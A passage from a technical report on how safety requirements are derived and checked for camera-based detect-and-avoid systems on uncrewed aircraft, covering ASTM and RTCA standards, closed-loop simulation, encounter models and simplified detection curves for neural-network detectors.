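where v is the share of encounters with the intruder in view and n is the number of useful looks. With γ = 0.3, the detector needs at least the following p, rounded up:

| Detection range | Useful looks | p needed with 100° lens | p needed with 60° lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 1 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 1,130 m | 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 1,390 m | 4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

A longer detection range or a wider lens makes up for a less reliable detector. Both help less in practice than in theory, because misses tend to occur several in a row.

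A separate minimum for each parameter can't capture these trade-offs. A rule that required a range of 1,130 m, a p of 0.65 and a 60° lens would be safe, but it would reject a detector with a range of 1,390 m and a p of 0.45, whose failure probability is only 0.27. A rule that used the lowest value of each parameter in the table would be worse, because it would admit a detector with a range of 1,000 m, a p of 0.29 and a 60° lens, which fails in 77% of encounters.

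Some limits apply to one component regardless of the others. For example, a lens that has the intruder in view in less than 70% of encounters fails this threshold no matter how good the detector is.

Designers need the whole region because improving one characteristic often worsens another. A wider lens spreads the same pixels over a larger angle, so a distant aircraft covers fewer of them. With an image 4,000 pixels wide, a detector that needs 25 pixels across an 11 m wingspan would find the aircraft at about 1.7 km through the 60° lens but at 1.0 km through the 100° lens. The narrower lens therefore gives six useful looks instead of one, which lowers the required p from 0.74 to 0.30. In this example the narrower lens is the better choice, even though it misses a fifth of the intruders entirely.

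### Limits for the whole system

ASTM International's standard F3442 covers smaller uncrewed aircraft that may meet crewed ones in low- and medium-risk airspace. It applies mostly to flights below about 1,200 ft (ASTM International, *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, 2025). The 2023 edition sets safety limits for the detect and avoid system as a whole and leaves the choice of sensors and system design open.

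*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains that these limits are risk ratios. They apply to NMACs and to losses of well clear, in which an intruder enters a larger volume around the aircraft. For F3442, that volume extends 2,000 ft horizontally and 250 ft vertically. The limits cover intruders with and without ADS-B, a system that broadcasts an aircraft's position by radio. The numerical limits are in the standard, which ASTM sells for $113.

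F3442 also uses example simulations to derive sensor requirements. According to Riedel, a developer whose sensors meet these requirements can claim to meet the risk ratios without simulating encounters. This saves a small manufacturer a lot of work, but the claim depends on the new aircraft resembling the simulated ones.

The 2025 edition was still the most recent in September 2026, but its limits may change. ASTM International began revising it in July 2025, as described in *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). ASTM plans to review the risk ratios against newer research, including a study of how well pilots see other aircraft, and to explain new probabilistic definitions of a loss of well clear and of the event that stands in for a collision. It is also planning a separate standard for systems that rely on radio signals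 from other aircraft. The risk limits in that standard may differ from those in F3442, according to ASTM's *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements*.

The choice of stand-in event affects the whole calculation. RTCA's standard for smaller drones, DO-396, counts an NMAC between two such drones only when they come within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically. A smaller volume means fewer would-be NMACs and a higher probability that each is a collision. A system may also be better at preventing one kind of event than another, so developers can't compare risk ratios that use different definitions.

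### Requirements for cameras and radars

RTCA has written more detailed requirements for individual components. Its main detect and avoid standard, DO-365C, is for uncrewed aircraft above 55 lb. It covers staying well clear and leaves last-moment collision avoidance to a separate system. Other standards cover the sensors, including DO-387 for visible-light and infrared sensors. Serres and colleagues list DO-387's minimum requirements for cameras next to the values they simulated. The errors are standard deviations.

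| | Minimum in DO-387 | Simulated camera |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) | 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) |
| Error in distance | At most 12% | 3% |
| Error in closing speed | At most 20% | 5% |
| Error in how fast the intruder's direction changes | Below 2.1 milliradians per second | 1.4 milliradians per second |

The simulated camera was better than the minimum in every row, so its risk ratios don't show that a camera that only just meets the standard is safe. The difference in detection range alone could matter. In these simulations, the avoidance software is meant to issue its most urgent alert 20 seconds before an intruder without a transponder comes within 2,200 ft (670 m). The camera needs five seconds after first detecting an intruder to produce a usable closing speed. At 130 m/s, a camera with the minimum range would produce one 18 seconds before the intruder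 reached the 670 m boundary, which is too late for the alert, while the simulated camera would produce one 25 seconds before.

The minimum range of 3.7 km is also far greater than the distance to the aircraft in nearly all AVOIDDS test images, so a detector's score on those images gives almost no information about whether it could meet DO-387.

RTCA's air-to-air radar standard, DO-366A, varies the required range with the intruder's size and direction. Serres and colleagues took three radar classes from it and gave the longest-range class to the fastest aircraft. For a small, slow intruder, the required ranges are:

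| Radar class | Aircraft's top speed | Range ahead | Range 110° to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 291 knots | 5.08 nautical miles | 0.81 nautical miles |
| A2 | 200 knots | 3.75 nautical miles | 1.65 nautical miles |
| A3 | 110 knots | 2.57 nautical miles | 1.44 nautical miles |

The likely reason is that closing speed depends on the angle of approach. Two aircraft flying at the same speed on a collision course close at their combined speed when they meet head-on, but at half that speed when each sees the other 60° off its nose. An intruder must be faster than the ownship to catch it from behind, and few small aircraft are faster than a 291-knot drone. The fastest aircraft therefore needs the longest range ahead and the shortest to the side. A single minimum range for all directions would make its radar much heavier or much less safe.

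### Testing how much error is acceptable

To test the accuracy requirements for a ground radar, Serres and colleagues increased its errors to up to four times the required limits and simulated a million encounters at each setting. Errors in horizontal position and speed made little difference until they reached three times the limit. Vertical errors were much more harmful because they can make the avoidance software treat a climbing intruder as descending. In encounters between aircraft under air traffic control, tripling the vertical errors raised the risk ratio above 1, which means the aircraft would have been safer without the system.

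They then repeated some runs, allowing the ownship to turn but not climb or descend. With four times the normal vertical error, the risk ratio fell. With twice the normal error, it was similar to airborne radar's, and Serres and colleagues suggest that this much error could be acceptable against aircraft without transponders. The acceptable vertical error therefore depends on which manoeuvres the aircraft uses.

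Increasing one kind of error at a time leaves most combinations untested, and two errors that are harmless alone might be dangerous together. Simulating every combination would take too long, so some studies fit a surrogate model, a quick approximation of the simulator built from a limited number of runs. Others use adaptive sampling, which chooses each new run based on the results so far. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues mention both as ways to derive sensor requirements more efficiently.

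### What the camera requirement assumes

If η is inside the camera's safe region, the failure probability is below γ, provided that the avoidance logic, the aircraft and the traffic are as assumed. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component comes with a guarantee that holds as long as certain assumptions about everything around it are true. A camera team can then test a new network against the region without simulating the whole aircraft again. But if an assumption is false, the aircraft can be unsafe even though the camera meets its requirement.

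Serres and colleagues simulated radars with alert settings meant for slower aircraft without transponders. Risk ratios were much higher when they used the same radars and settings against faster traffic. The software's alerts came too late to avoid an NMAC with the faster intruders, and measurement errors mattered more at the longer distances.

Serres and colleagues also paired the same ground radar and transponder-based sensors with three types of aircraft, which climb at 2,500, 1,500 and 500 ft/min. The risk ratios were around 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. With a limit of 0.3, these sensors would be good enough for the first two aircraft but not for the slowest-climbing one.

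Greater agility did not always make up for a worse sensor. With the camera, the usual order reversed in flights up to 1,200 ft, and the aircraft with the best climb rate did worst. It was also the fastest, and the camera's errors grew with closing speed until the software often found no safe direction to recommend. When Serres and colleagues removed those cases and included higher altitudes, the usual order returned.

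Adding TCAS advisories generally improved results for the two faster-climbing aircraft but worsened them for the slowest, probably because TCAS only tells aircraft to climb or descend. In one set of simulations, adding ADS-B reports with altitudes rounded to 100 ft increased the risk ratio. As the software that combines the sensors switched between them, its estimate of the intruder's vertical speed became less steady.

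F3442 and DO-396 assume that pilots of crewed aircraft can't see the drone and so won't try to avoid it. This matters because two aircraft that manoeuvre without coordinating are at greater risk than a pair in which only one manoeuvres. ASTM International's 2023 edition of F3442 covered drones up to 25 ft across and slower than 100 knots, and both standards rule out transponders and ADS-B transmitters on the drone. Riedel warns that bright strobe lights could make the assumption false. An operator who adds a strobe to make a drone safer could therefore invalidate the analysis behind its camera requirement without changing the camera.

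How much work a change causes depends on where it enters the calculation:

| Change | What engineers must redo |
|---|---|
| Acceptable collision rate, or would-be NMACs per hour | Recalculate γ and compare the existing simulation results with it |
| How common each type of encounter is | Reweight the existing results, if they include enough of every type, and recalculate γ |
| New types of encounter, such as faster intruders | Update the encounter model, then repeat the simulations and find the new safe region |
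| Aircraft performance, delays or avoidance software | Repeat the simulations and find the new safe region |
| Camera or neural network | Measure the new η and check that it is inside the existing region |

Reweighting works because a simulated encounter stays valid when only its probability changes. Serres and colleagues already rely on this when they simulate far more NMACs than real traffic would produce, then weight each encounter to match how often it would occur in real traffic.

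Replacing the network seems to be the easiest change, but only if η captures everything about the detector that affects safety. The three numbers in the 2023 study don't measure consecutive missed detections, for example, so a new type of network may still need closed-loop simulation.

After testing three detect and avoid sensors in flight, Canada's National Research Council concluded in *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) that each combination of sensor, aircraft and airspace needs its own assessment of the risk ratio. This stricter position conflicts with the F3442 shortcut of relying on example simulations. The results from Serres and colleagues support the Canadian position, at least for aircraft or traffic that differ much from the examples, because the same sensors gave risk ratios from about 0.1 to 0.4 on different aircraft.

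## Building the closed-loop simulator

The same sensors can be safe on one aircraft and unsafe on another, so a simulator for testing a camera system must also model the aircraft, the traffic and the avoidance logic. Engineers have to decide how realistic to make each part. More realistic models take more computing time, but models that are too simple can hide failures or produce ones that would not happen in flight.

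### The simulation loop

The following loop estimates the failure probability of one design from N encounters:

```
failures = 0
repeat N times:
    draw an encounter from the encounter model
    draw the weather, time of day, place and intruder type
    near_miss = false
    for each time step:
        image    = view from the ownship's camera
        found    = detector(image)
        estimate = intruder's position and motion, if found
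        advisory = avoidance_logic(estimate, previous advisory)
        move the ownship according to the advisory
        move the intruder along its track
        if within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically:
            near_miss = true
    if near_miss: failures = failures + 1
P_fail = failures / N
```

Each part has simpler and more realistic versions:

| Part | Simple version | More realistic version |
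|---|---|---|
| Encounter model | Straight tracks at random speeds and angles | Tracks from a model fitted to radar data |
| Image source | No image; a random draw decides whether the detector finds the intruder | A rendered image at every time step |
| State estimate | The intruder's true position | Distance and speed estimated from images, with errors |
| Avoidance logic | An open-source approximation | The software that will fly |
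| Aircraft motion | The same response every time | Varying delays, with a model of the autopilot |
| Failure test | Distance at each time step | Closest distance between time steps as well |

The length of the time step affects whether the failure test detects an NMAC. Two light aircraft closing at 130 m/s move 130 m relative to each other in one second. If they pass 140 m apart horizontally, they are within 500 ft (152 m) of each other for only 120 m of that motion, so a check once per second can miss the NMAC. In AVOIDDS, the aircraft would pass at most 100 m apart without a manoeuvre, so they would be within 500 ft for at least 230 m of relative motion, long enough for at least one check. Two jets closing at 500 m/s could pass through the whole NMAC volume between checks.

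The avoidance logic is easier to model accurately, because the simulator can often run the real software. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* describes a simulator from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and its partners that runs implementations of TCAS II, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft. AVOIDDS uses VerticalCAS instead, so its NMAC rates may not apply to an aircraft with the certified logic.

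### Encounters from chosen ranges or radar data

AVOIDDS constructs each encounter backwards from the closest approach. The simulator draws these values, with every value in a range equally likely:

- a speed of 60 to 70 m/s for each aircraft;
- a horizontal miss distance of 0 to 100 m;
- a vertical miss distance of up to 30 m, above or below;
- a relative heading of 100 to 260 degrees, where 180 is head-on.

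These values determine two straight tracks, which the simulator rotates and shifts to a random position in the region. Each run starts 40 seconds before the closest approach. Two aircraft flying at 65 m/s are then 5.2 km apart if they are head-on and 4.0 km apart at the most oblique angle.

Smyers and colleagues chose the headings so that the intruder would usually be in the camera's view. Their encounters therefore leave out overtaking aircraft and most aircraft approaching from the side, which a forward-facing camera cannot detect. A developer who needs the risk ratio for all traffic must add those encounters.

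Straight tracks are also an easy test for the avoidance logic. Stroeve simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters between aircraft flying at 250 to 300 knots, all of which would be NMACs without avoidance. When both aircraft flew straight, with perfect sensors and standard pilot responses, TCAS II and ACAS Xa prevented practically every NMAC. Both systems left some risk when the aircraft levelled off or started to climb or descend. In these simulations both aircraft carried the system, so the results don't transfer to encounters where only one aircraft has a camera-based system. But they suggest that AVOIDDS tests the detector much harder than it tests the logic.

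Encounter models fitted to radar data include turns and changes in vertical speed. The models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. Analysts search the tracks for encounters and extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate. They then fit a joint distribution to these variables, which preserves the relationships between them. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce too many slow aircraft at high altitude.

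A Bayesian network represents such a distribution as a series of smaller ones, each conditional on a few other variables. These encounter models often use two networks. The first generates the starting situation. For example, it might draw an altitude of 3,000 ft, then a speed from those common at that altitude, then a vertical rate from those common at that altitude and speed. The second, a dynamic Bayesian network, generates the motion from one time step to the next. An aircraft that is turning now will probably still be turning a second later, but it may straighten out. Repeating this step produces a complete track.

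The model pairs the two aircraft differently depending on whether anyone is coordinating them. A correlated model describes aircraft that have transponders and are in contact with air traffic control. It generates both tracks together, because a controller who tells one aircraft to descend may tell the other to hold its altitude. An uncorrelated model describes aircraft flying by sight without such coordination, so it generates each track independently and then combines the two into an encounter.

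Cameras matter most for intruders without transponders, so uncorrelated models are more relevant. Katz and colleagues list versions for gliders, balloons, airships and small drones, and many are public. When there is too little data to fit a model for a new type of aircraft, analysts have to rely on expert judgement. According to Stroeve, developers used models of crewed aircraft for ACAS Xu because they lacked enough radar data on drones.

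Smyers and colleagues designed their simulator to accept other encounter models, so a developer could replace the straight tracks with radar-based ones. Those models describe motion but not the camera's view, so the developer must also decide how often each encounter happens under low cloud or against a hillside. AVOIDDS gives its six cloud types equal weight, which is useful for comparing them but won't match the weather at any particular airport.

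### Rendering images or drawing detections

AVOIDDS renders an image at every time step. The X-Plane window has to stay visible and full-screen throughout the run, and the user has to select each intruder type in X-Plane beforehand. At one image per simulated second, or 50 per encounter, the 8,640 encounters would need 432,000 images. In their 2023 study, Katz and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations of camera characteristics, or about 35 million encounters, which would need nearly 1.8 billion images. A renderer that produced ten images per second would take 12 hours for the 8,640 encounters and more than five years for the 35 million.

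Katz and colleagues made this feasible by replacing the image and the neural network with a random draw. If the intruder is in the field of view, the simulator looks up the probability of detection at that distance and randomly draws a detection or a miss. The probabilities come from a curve fitted to the results of two networks. Engineers can also test a camera that does not exist yet. They can double the detection range by changing a number, but with rendered images they would first have to train a network with that range.

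A detection curve based on distance alone treats an aircraft against a clear sky and one against a forest as equally visible. It also treats detections in successive images as independent. Suppose a detector finds the intruder in half of all images, and the ownship gets five usable images per encounter. If detections are independent, the detector misses the intruder in all five images in only 3% of encounters. With the same average detection rate, that figure rises to 50% if half of the intruders blend into the background throughout the approach and the detector always finds the others.

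Katz and colleagues set their curve at or below the networks' measured detection rates, then ran the real networks and the substitutes on the same 200 encounters. The substitutes produced more NMACs, as intended, and preserved the trends in safety. This check is fairly weak, because a rate of 30% measured on 200 encounters has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. A low curve also doesn't guarantee a pessimistic result in every case, since independent draws break up long runs of misses. And the networks ran on rendered images, so the comparison doesn't test how they would perform in a real sky.

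The two approaches work best together. Statistical draws are fast enough to search thousands of designs, and rendered encounters can then test the few that a developer might build.

### How rendered images differ from real ones

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review, attributes the gap between synthetic and real images to differences in object appearance, environment, sensor, background and scene composition. In *LAA3D*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured some of these differences for drones, helicopters and air taxis. They compared 15,000 real frames from online videos with 600,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator they extended to aircraft. The real images had richer contrast, stronger and more varied sensor noise, and more fine detail.

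Most of the aircraft in both sets were within 100 m of the camera, and the simulated cameras were on rooftops, towers and moving platforms. A distant aircraft seen from another aircraft covers far fewer pixels, so noise and blur probably matter more. These measurements also describe the images rather than the resulting detection errors.

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), which uses cameras on board aircraft, reports that detectors trained only on simulated images usually do worse on real ones. According to *SimD3* (2026), drone detectors have the same problem, and even a limited amount of real training data can help. Researchers commonly measure this drop in performance with mAP, according to *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025). However, the AVOIDDS results for Palo Alto and Boston showed that a loss in mAP need not mean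 more NMACs.

A detector may make different mistakes on rendered images than on real ones, depending partly on its training. The AVOIDDS detectors were trained on X-Plane images and are tested on more of them in the simulator, so their simulated NMAC rate is probably lower than it would be in real flight. A detector trained on real footage may perform worse in simulation than in real flight, because the rendered images differ from its training data. Smyers and colleagues leave measuring the gap between simulated and real performance to future work.

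One way to narrow the gap is to render only the intruder. A drone can photograph thousands of real backgrounds in one flight, whereas real encounters are rare, expensive to arrange and potentially dangerous. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) therefore uses generative models to paint aircraft into small patches of real high-resolution photographs. The method is meant for producing training images and would be harder to use in closed loop, because a recorded background does not change when the simulated ownship climbs.

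### Sensor errors and pilot responses

AVOIDDS leaves out errors in the intruder's position and speed, although these errors can change which advisory the logic selects. Engineers have often handled altimeter errors outside the simulation, by simulating each encounter once with perfect altimeters and then adding a random error to the final vertical separation.

Stroeve shows why this shortcut fails. In one encounter, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, the system first advises that pilot to keep descending, then to climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart vertically. The combined altimeter error of two such aircraft has a standard deviation of 76 ft, so adding it afterwards would produce an NMAC only if the error were about 17 standard deviations, which would essentially never happen. With sensor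 errors inside the loop, some runs end in an NMAC because the system advises the pilot to descend faster instead of to climb.

Stroeve then compared the two methods across the four sets of encounters. On straight tracks, both gave an NMAC probability of about zero. In the other sets, putting the altimeter errors inside the loop raised the estimate by the following amounts:

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
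|---|---|---|
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

These are relative increases, and the 63% is less alarming than it looks because sensor errors added very little risk in encounters with only horizontal turns. There is still a strong reason to simulate errors inside the loop: the shortcut never overestimated the risk in these sets and often underestimated it.

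Stroeve's error models combine a bias that stays the same for the whole encounter, like an altimeter that reads 50 ft too high, with jitter that changes at every time step but depends partly on its previous value. The same structure could improve a statistical detector. The simulator would draw the intruder's visibility against its background once per encounter, then vary it slightly from image to image. This would produce the runs of misses that independent draws leave out.

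Pilots had an even larger effect than sensors. In the standard model, pilots respond to the first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 or 0.35 g. Stroeve let the delay and acceleration vary and, in some versions, let pilots ignore advisories. This variation was typically the largest source of NMACs and mattered much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. A late response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart with standard responses and 450 ft apart when one pilot ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded late, the two manoeuvres conflicted and caused an NMAC.

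An autopilot removes much of this variation, but many uncrewed aircraft have a remote pilot. Stroeve simulated two drones flying at 110 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, with one remote pilot following ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear after a 12-second delay. That pilot's drone kept turning away and back without getting past the other. The two never came closer than 1.4 km, so a simulator that counted only NMACs would record a success. A 50-second run would also be too short to show the problem.

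### ViSafe in simulation and in flight

Kapoor and colleagues tested their vision-only system, ViSafe, both ways. Unlike AVOIDDS, ViSafe estimates the intruder's distance from the images. It then changes the ownship's speed and heading only as much as needed to keep the two aircraft apart. Its detector was trained on Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset, which consists of real flight footage.

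For the simulated tests, the researchers built a virtual copy of the test site (a digital twin) from satellite imagery, terrain maps and map data. The simulator sent its rendered images to the same kind of computer that flew on the drone, so the tests included the real processing delays. The researchers combined ten weather and lighting conditions with three encounter types, each with the intruder above or below the horizon. They ran each of the 60 resulting scenarios 200 times, for a total of 12,000 simulated encounters.

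About 80 hours of flight testing at two sites produced 17 encounters for comparison. The table below counts the encounters in which the aircraft came closer than the permitted distance with ViSafe on; without ViSafe, they did so in every encounter. The last two rows regroup the encounters in the first three.

| Encounter | Simulated | Flown |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, closing at 20 m/s | 2,213 of 4,000 (55%) | 2 of 4 |
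| Overtaking, closing at 5 m/s | 1,759 of 4,000 (44%) | 1 of 4 |
| Crossing, closing at 11 m/s | 2,099 of 4,000 (52%) | 1 of 4 |
| Intruder above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
| Intruder below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

For the flown head-on and crossing encounters, Kapoor and colleagues print NMAC probabilities that don't match their own counts. Their risk ratios do match.

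The simulation correctly predicted that intruders below the horizon would be the main problem. In all four failures during flight, the intruder was below the horizon, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the horizon made no difference. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the detector loses track of the intruder when the background changes quickly. A statistical detector based on distance alone could not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason to render at least some encounters.

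There were too few flights to check the simulated rates themselves. Four failures in six flights are compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 96%, and no failures in six flights are compatible with a rate of up to 46%. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the digital twin gives a conservative estimate, because the failure rates were lower in flight. They suggest that the larger number of simulated runs captured more unusual cases, but more runs don't raise the average failure rate, even though they do find more of these cases.

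Another possible explanation is that the flown encounters needed a smaller manoeuvre to reach a given separation. Without avoidance, the head-on aircraft passed about 20 m apart in simulation and 41 m apart in flight, and the overtaking aircraft passed 23 m and 44 m apart. The drone also used different autopilot software from the simulator. Five more flights had no failures, including two against a faster intruder closing at 40 m/s, but the reported simulations did not include that closing speed.

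### Checking the simulator part by part

Flight tests give more information when engineers use them to check the simulator's parts as well as its final failure rate. Engineers can use the recorded position and orientation of both aircraft to render the same views, then run the detector on the real and rendered images. Any difference in detections comes from the images. Next, they can feed the recorded detections to the simulated avoidance logic and compare its advisories with those issued in flight. Finally, they can compare the simulated and recorded manoeuvres that follow the same advisory.

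This needs far fewer flights because each flight provides measurements as well as a pass or fail. Suppose the distance at first detection varies between flights with a standard deviation of 150 m. The average over twelve flights would have a standard error of about 43 m. That is precise enough to reveal a simulator whose detections come 100 m too early, or 0.8 seconds at 130 m/s. Kapoor and colleagues plan to use their recorded flight data to make their simulation more realistic.

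The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and used the data to update and validate its simulation tools. The team also collected pilots' opinions of the alerts and found several performance problems. Katz and colleagues stress that such tests are not meant to prove that a system meets its safety target, partly because the aircraft must stay safely separated. Even 279 realistic encounters without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. The team later flew the system across the United States for nine months in ordinary, unscripted conditions, which led to further changes in the traffic alerts and tracking software.

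A simulator that matches these flights can still give misleading results if the developers also used it to design the system. Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa's performance fell more than TCAS II's when altimeter errors were simulated inside the loop because its designers had tuned it on simulations that used the shortcut. This is only a possible explanation, but it supports Stroeve's recommendation that regulators test a system with different models from those used to design it. For a camera system, that would mean using a different renderer, encounter model and set of error models, along with real images that the developers have never used.

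## Describing the detector with a few parameters

The main AVOIDDS detector has 11.2 million trainable weights, and the detectors that Corso and colleagues trained have 7.2 million. Engineers can't search that many dimensions for safe combinations. A list of safe weights wouldn't be much use anyway, because a network with a different architecture has different weights even if it finds the same aircraft at the same distances. Katz and colleagues therefore replace the detector in the simulator with three numbers, which may not capture everything about the detector that affects safety.

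### Choosing the parameters

A parameter is worth including if it changes the failure probability, engineers can measure it on a real detector, and designers know how to improve it. *Suraksha*, a safety evaluation framework for self-driving cars, similarly argues that choosing perception components without analysing their effects on the whole system may compromise safety.

Field of view meets all three conditions, since a designer can look it up and change it by fitting another lens. An intruder's paint colour may also affect safety, but the designer can't control it, so it belongs in the description of the traffic.

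The right parameters depend on the task. In another example from Katz and colleagues, a camera watches a pendulum that a controller must keep upright. The risk comes from wrong measurements, so η consists of the standard deviations of the errors in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. In the aircraft example, η is [x₀, y₀, horizontal field of view]. The first two numbers describe how detection falls with distance, and none of the three describes measurement errors.

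The encounters come from a model by Corso and colleagues, in which the intruder's course is up to 60° away from head-on. When two aircraft fly at the same speed on a collision course, the intruder appears at half that angle from the other aircraft's nose. A 60° field of view covers 30° on either side, so it just includes all of these intruders, while a 30° field of view includes only about half.

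Without avoidance, every encounter in this model would be an NMAC. With a 30° lens, about half would therefore still end in an NMAC, and no detector could bring the failure probability below the threshold of 0.3. Widening the lens from 60° to 100° adds little in these encounters but would matter much more in traffic that includes aircraft approaching from the side.

### The detection curve

The probability of detecting an intruder in view at distance r is

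P_detect(r) = y₀ × (1 − r/x₀) if r is between 200 and 1,000 m, and 0 otherwise

This is a straight line with a cut-off at each end. If x₀ is 2,000 m and y₀ is 1, the probability is 1 − 500/2,000, or 0.75, at 500 m, 0.55 at 900 m, and 0.5 just inside 1,000 m. Beyond 1,000 m it drops to zero. Katz and colleagues try values of x₀ from 1,000 to 3,000 m and of y₀ from 0.8 to 1.2. The table compares the weakest and strongest combinations with the one above.

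| x₀ | y₀ | 250 m | 500 m | 900 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 m | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3,000 m | 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The parameter x₀ is the distance at which the line would reach zero if it continued. It differs from the maximum detection range, which is 1,000 m or less for every design in the study. The parameter y₀ is the line's height at zero distance, where the formula doesn't apply, so it isn't a probability. The strongest combination gives an impossible probability of 1.10 at 250 m, which a simulator would presumably treat as certain detection.

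The far end of the line matters most because the ownship needs time to climb or descend after detecting the intruder. The aircraft in this encounter model fly at 45 to 55 m/s, so a typical head-on pair closes at 100 m/s. The avoidance logic of Corso and colleagues commands a climb or descent at 8 m/s, so gaining the 50 m that their NMAC limit requires takes at least 6.25 seconds. If the aircraft start at the same altitude, the ownship must detect the intruder by about 725 m to gain that height before the two are within 100 m horizontally. At one image per second, the detector gets two or three images of the intruder between 1,000 m and 725 m.

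At these distances, x₀ affects the detection probability more than y₀ does. With y₀ at 1, raising x₀ from 1,000 to 3,000 m increases the probability at 900 m from 0.10 to 0.70. With x₀ at 2,000 m, raising y₀ from 0.8 to 1.2 increases it only from 0.44 to 0.66.

The model's 1,000 m cut-off excludes detections at longer range, which is cautious but hides the benefit of a better camera. In the earlier example of two light aircraft closing at 130 m/s, the ownship had to detect the intruder by 870 m, which leaves about one useful look after the intruder crosses the cut-off. A developer whose detector works at 2 km would have to move the cut-off and repeat the simulations.

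### Keeping the line below the measurements

To fit the line, Katz and colleagues ran two of the networks from Corso and colleagues, the baseline and a risk-driven one, on images with the intruder's positions spread evenly over the camera's view. They plotted the detection rate against distance and chose x₀ and y₀ so that the line never rose above the measured curve.

Many lines satisfy this condition. In the following invented example, both fitted lines stay below the measured rates.

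| Distance | Measured rate | x₀ = 2,000 m, y₀ = 0.95 | x₀ = 3,000 m, y₀ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 500 m | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 700 m | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 900 m | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

For a given x₀, the highest allowed y₀ is the smallest value of the measured rate divided by (1 − r/x₀). With x₀ at 2,000 m, the smallest value occurs at 700 m and is 0.62/0.65, or about 0.95, so the poor result at that range lowers the whole line. The second line is lower at 300 m but higher at 900 m, where a detection is more useful. Since both lines underestimate the detector, the developer needs only one of them to fall in the safe region.

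The measured rates are uncertain. If the rate at 700 m comes from 200 images, its standard error is 3.4 percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 0.55. A cautious developer would fit the line below the lower end of each rate's uncertainty range. The rates are also averages over different conditions. The main AVOIDDS detector, for example, had a recall of 0.930 under high cirrus and 0.846 in stratus, so a line just below its average could be too high in stratus.

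Katz and colleagues checked the fit by running both networks and their fitted lines through the same 200 encounters. The lines produced more NMACs than the networks and preserved the trends in safety. The higher count is useful evidence that the lines were cautious in these encounters, although the paper's text doesn't give the counts needed to judge by how much. The agreement on trends is weaker evidence because, with only two networks, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

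### When misses coincide

Suppose an intruder closes at 130 m/s and the camera takes images at 950 m and 820 m, one second apart. Detection in either image would be early enough if the aircraft already differ by a few metres in altitude. With x₀ at 2,000 m and y₀ at 1, the detector misses the intruder with probability 0.475 in the first image and 0.41 in the second.

If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the intruder in both images is 0.475 × 0.41, or about 0.19. If they coincide as far as possible, every miss at 820 m follows a miss at 950 m, and the probability is 0.41. Between these extremes, it depends on the correlation ρ between the two misses:

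P(both missed) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the two miss probabilities. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.32.

A line that is cautious for each image can therefore be too optimistic for the encounter. Suppose a real detector finds the intruder 60% of the time at 950 m and 65% at 820 m, above the line's 52.5% and 59%. If it misses at 820 m only in encounters where it also missed at 950 m, it misses both times in 35% of encounters, almost twice the 19% that the line predicts with independent draws. With the same overlap in misses, it would need a detection rate of about 81% at 820 m to match that 19%.

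Katz and colleagues don't state how their simulator draws successive detections. The draws are probably independent, because the formula depends only on distance and not on earlier images. If so, the check on 200 encounters suggests that the lines were conservative enough to make up for any misses that occurred together. That check covered two networks on rendered images, and the result might not hold for a detector that struggles against a particular background.

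The effect also depends on what the aircraft does after a miss. In the formulation of Corso and colleagues, the avoidance logic receives the same input whether the detector misses an intruder or the sky is empty, so one detection may not be enough to complete a climb. A tracker, which predicts where the intruder should be when the detector misses it, could fill a short gap in detections. But the tracker's output depends on earlier images, and Corso and colleagues list this kind of filtering as a limitation of their method. Katz's thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), lists history dependence as future work.

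### The intruder that cannot answer

The simulators of Corso and colleagues and Smyers and colleagues both rely on transponder interrogation for everything except the detection itself, including the relative altitude and the time to loss of horizontal separation. An intruder without a working transponder can't reply, and if it has one, the ownship could interrogate it without a camera.

Without a reply, the system has to estimate the intruder's position and motion from the images or from another sensor. The next table shows the effect that errors in these estimates would have when the aircraft are 1,000 m apart and closing at 130 m/s, and are actually 6.5 seconds from coming within 500 ft horizontally. The errors in distance, closing speed and change of direction are the maximum standard deviations in DO-387, the RTCA camera standard.

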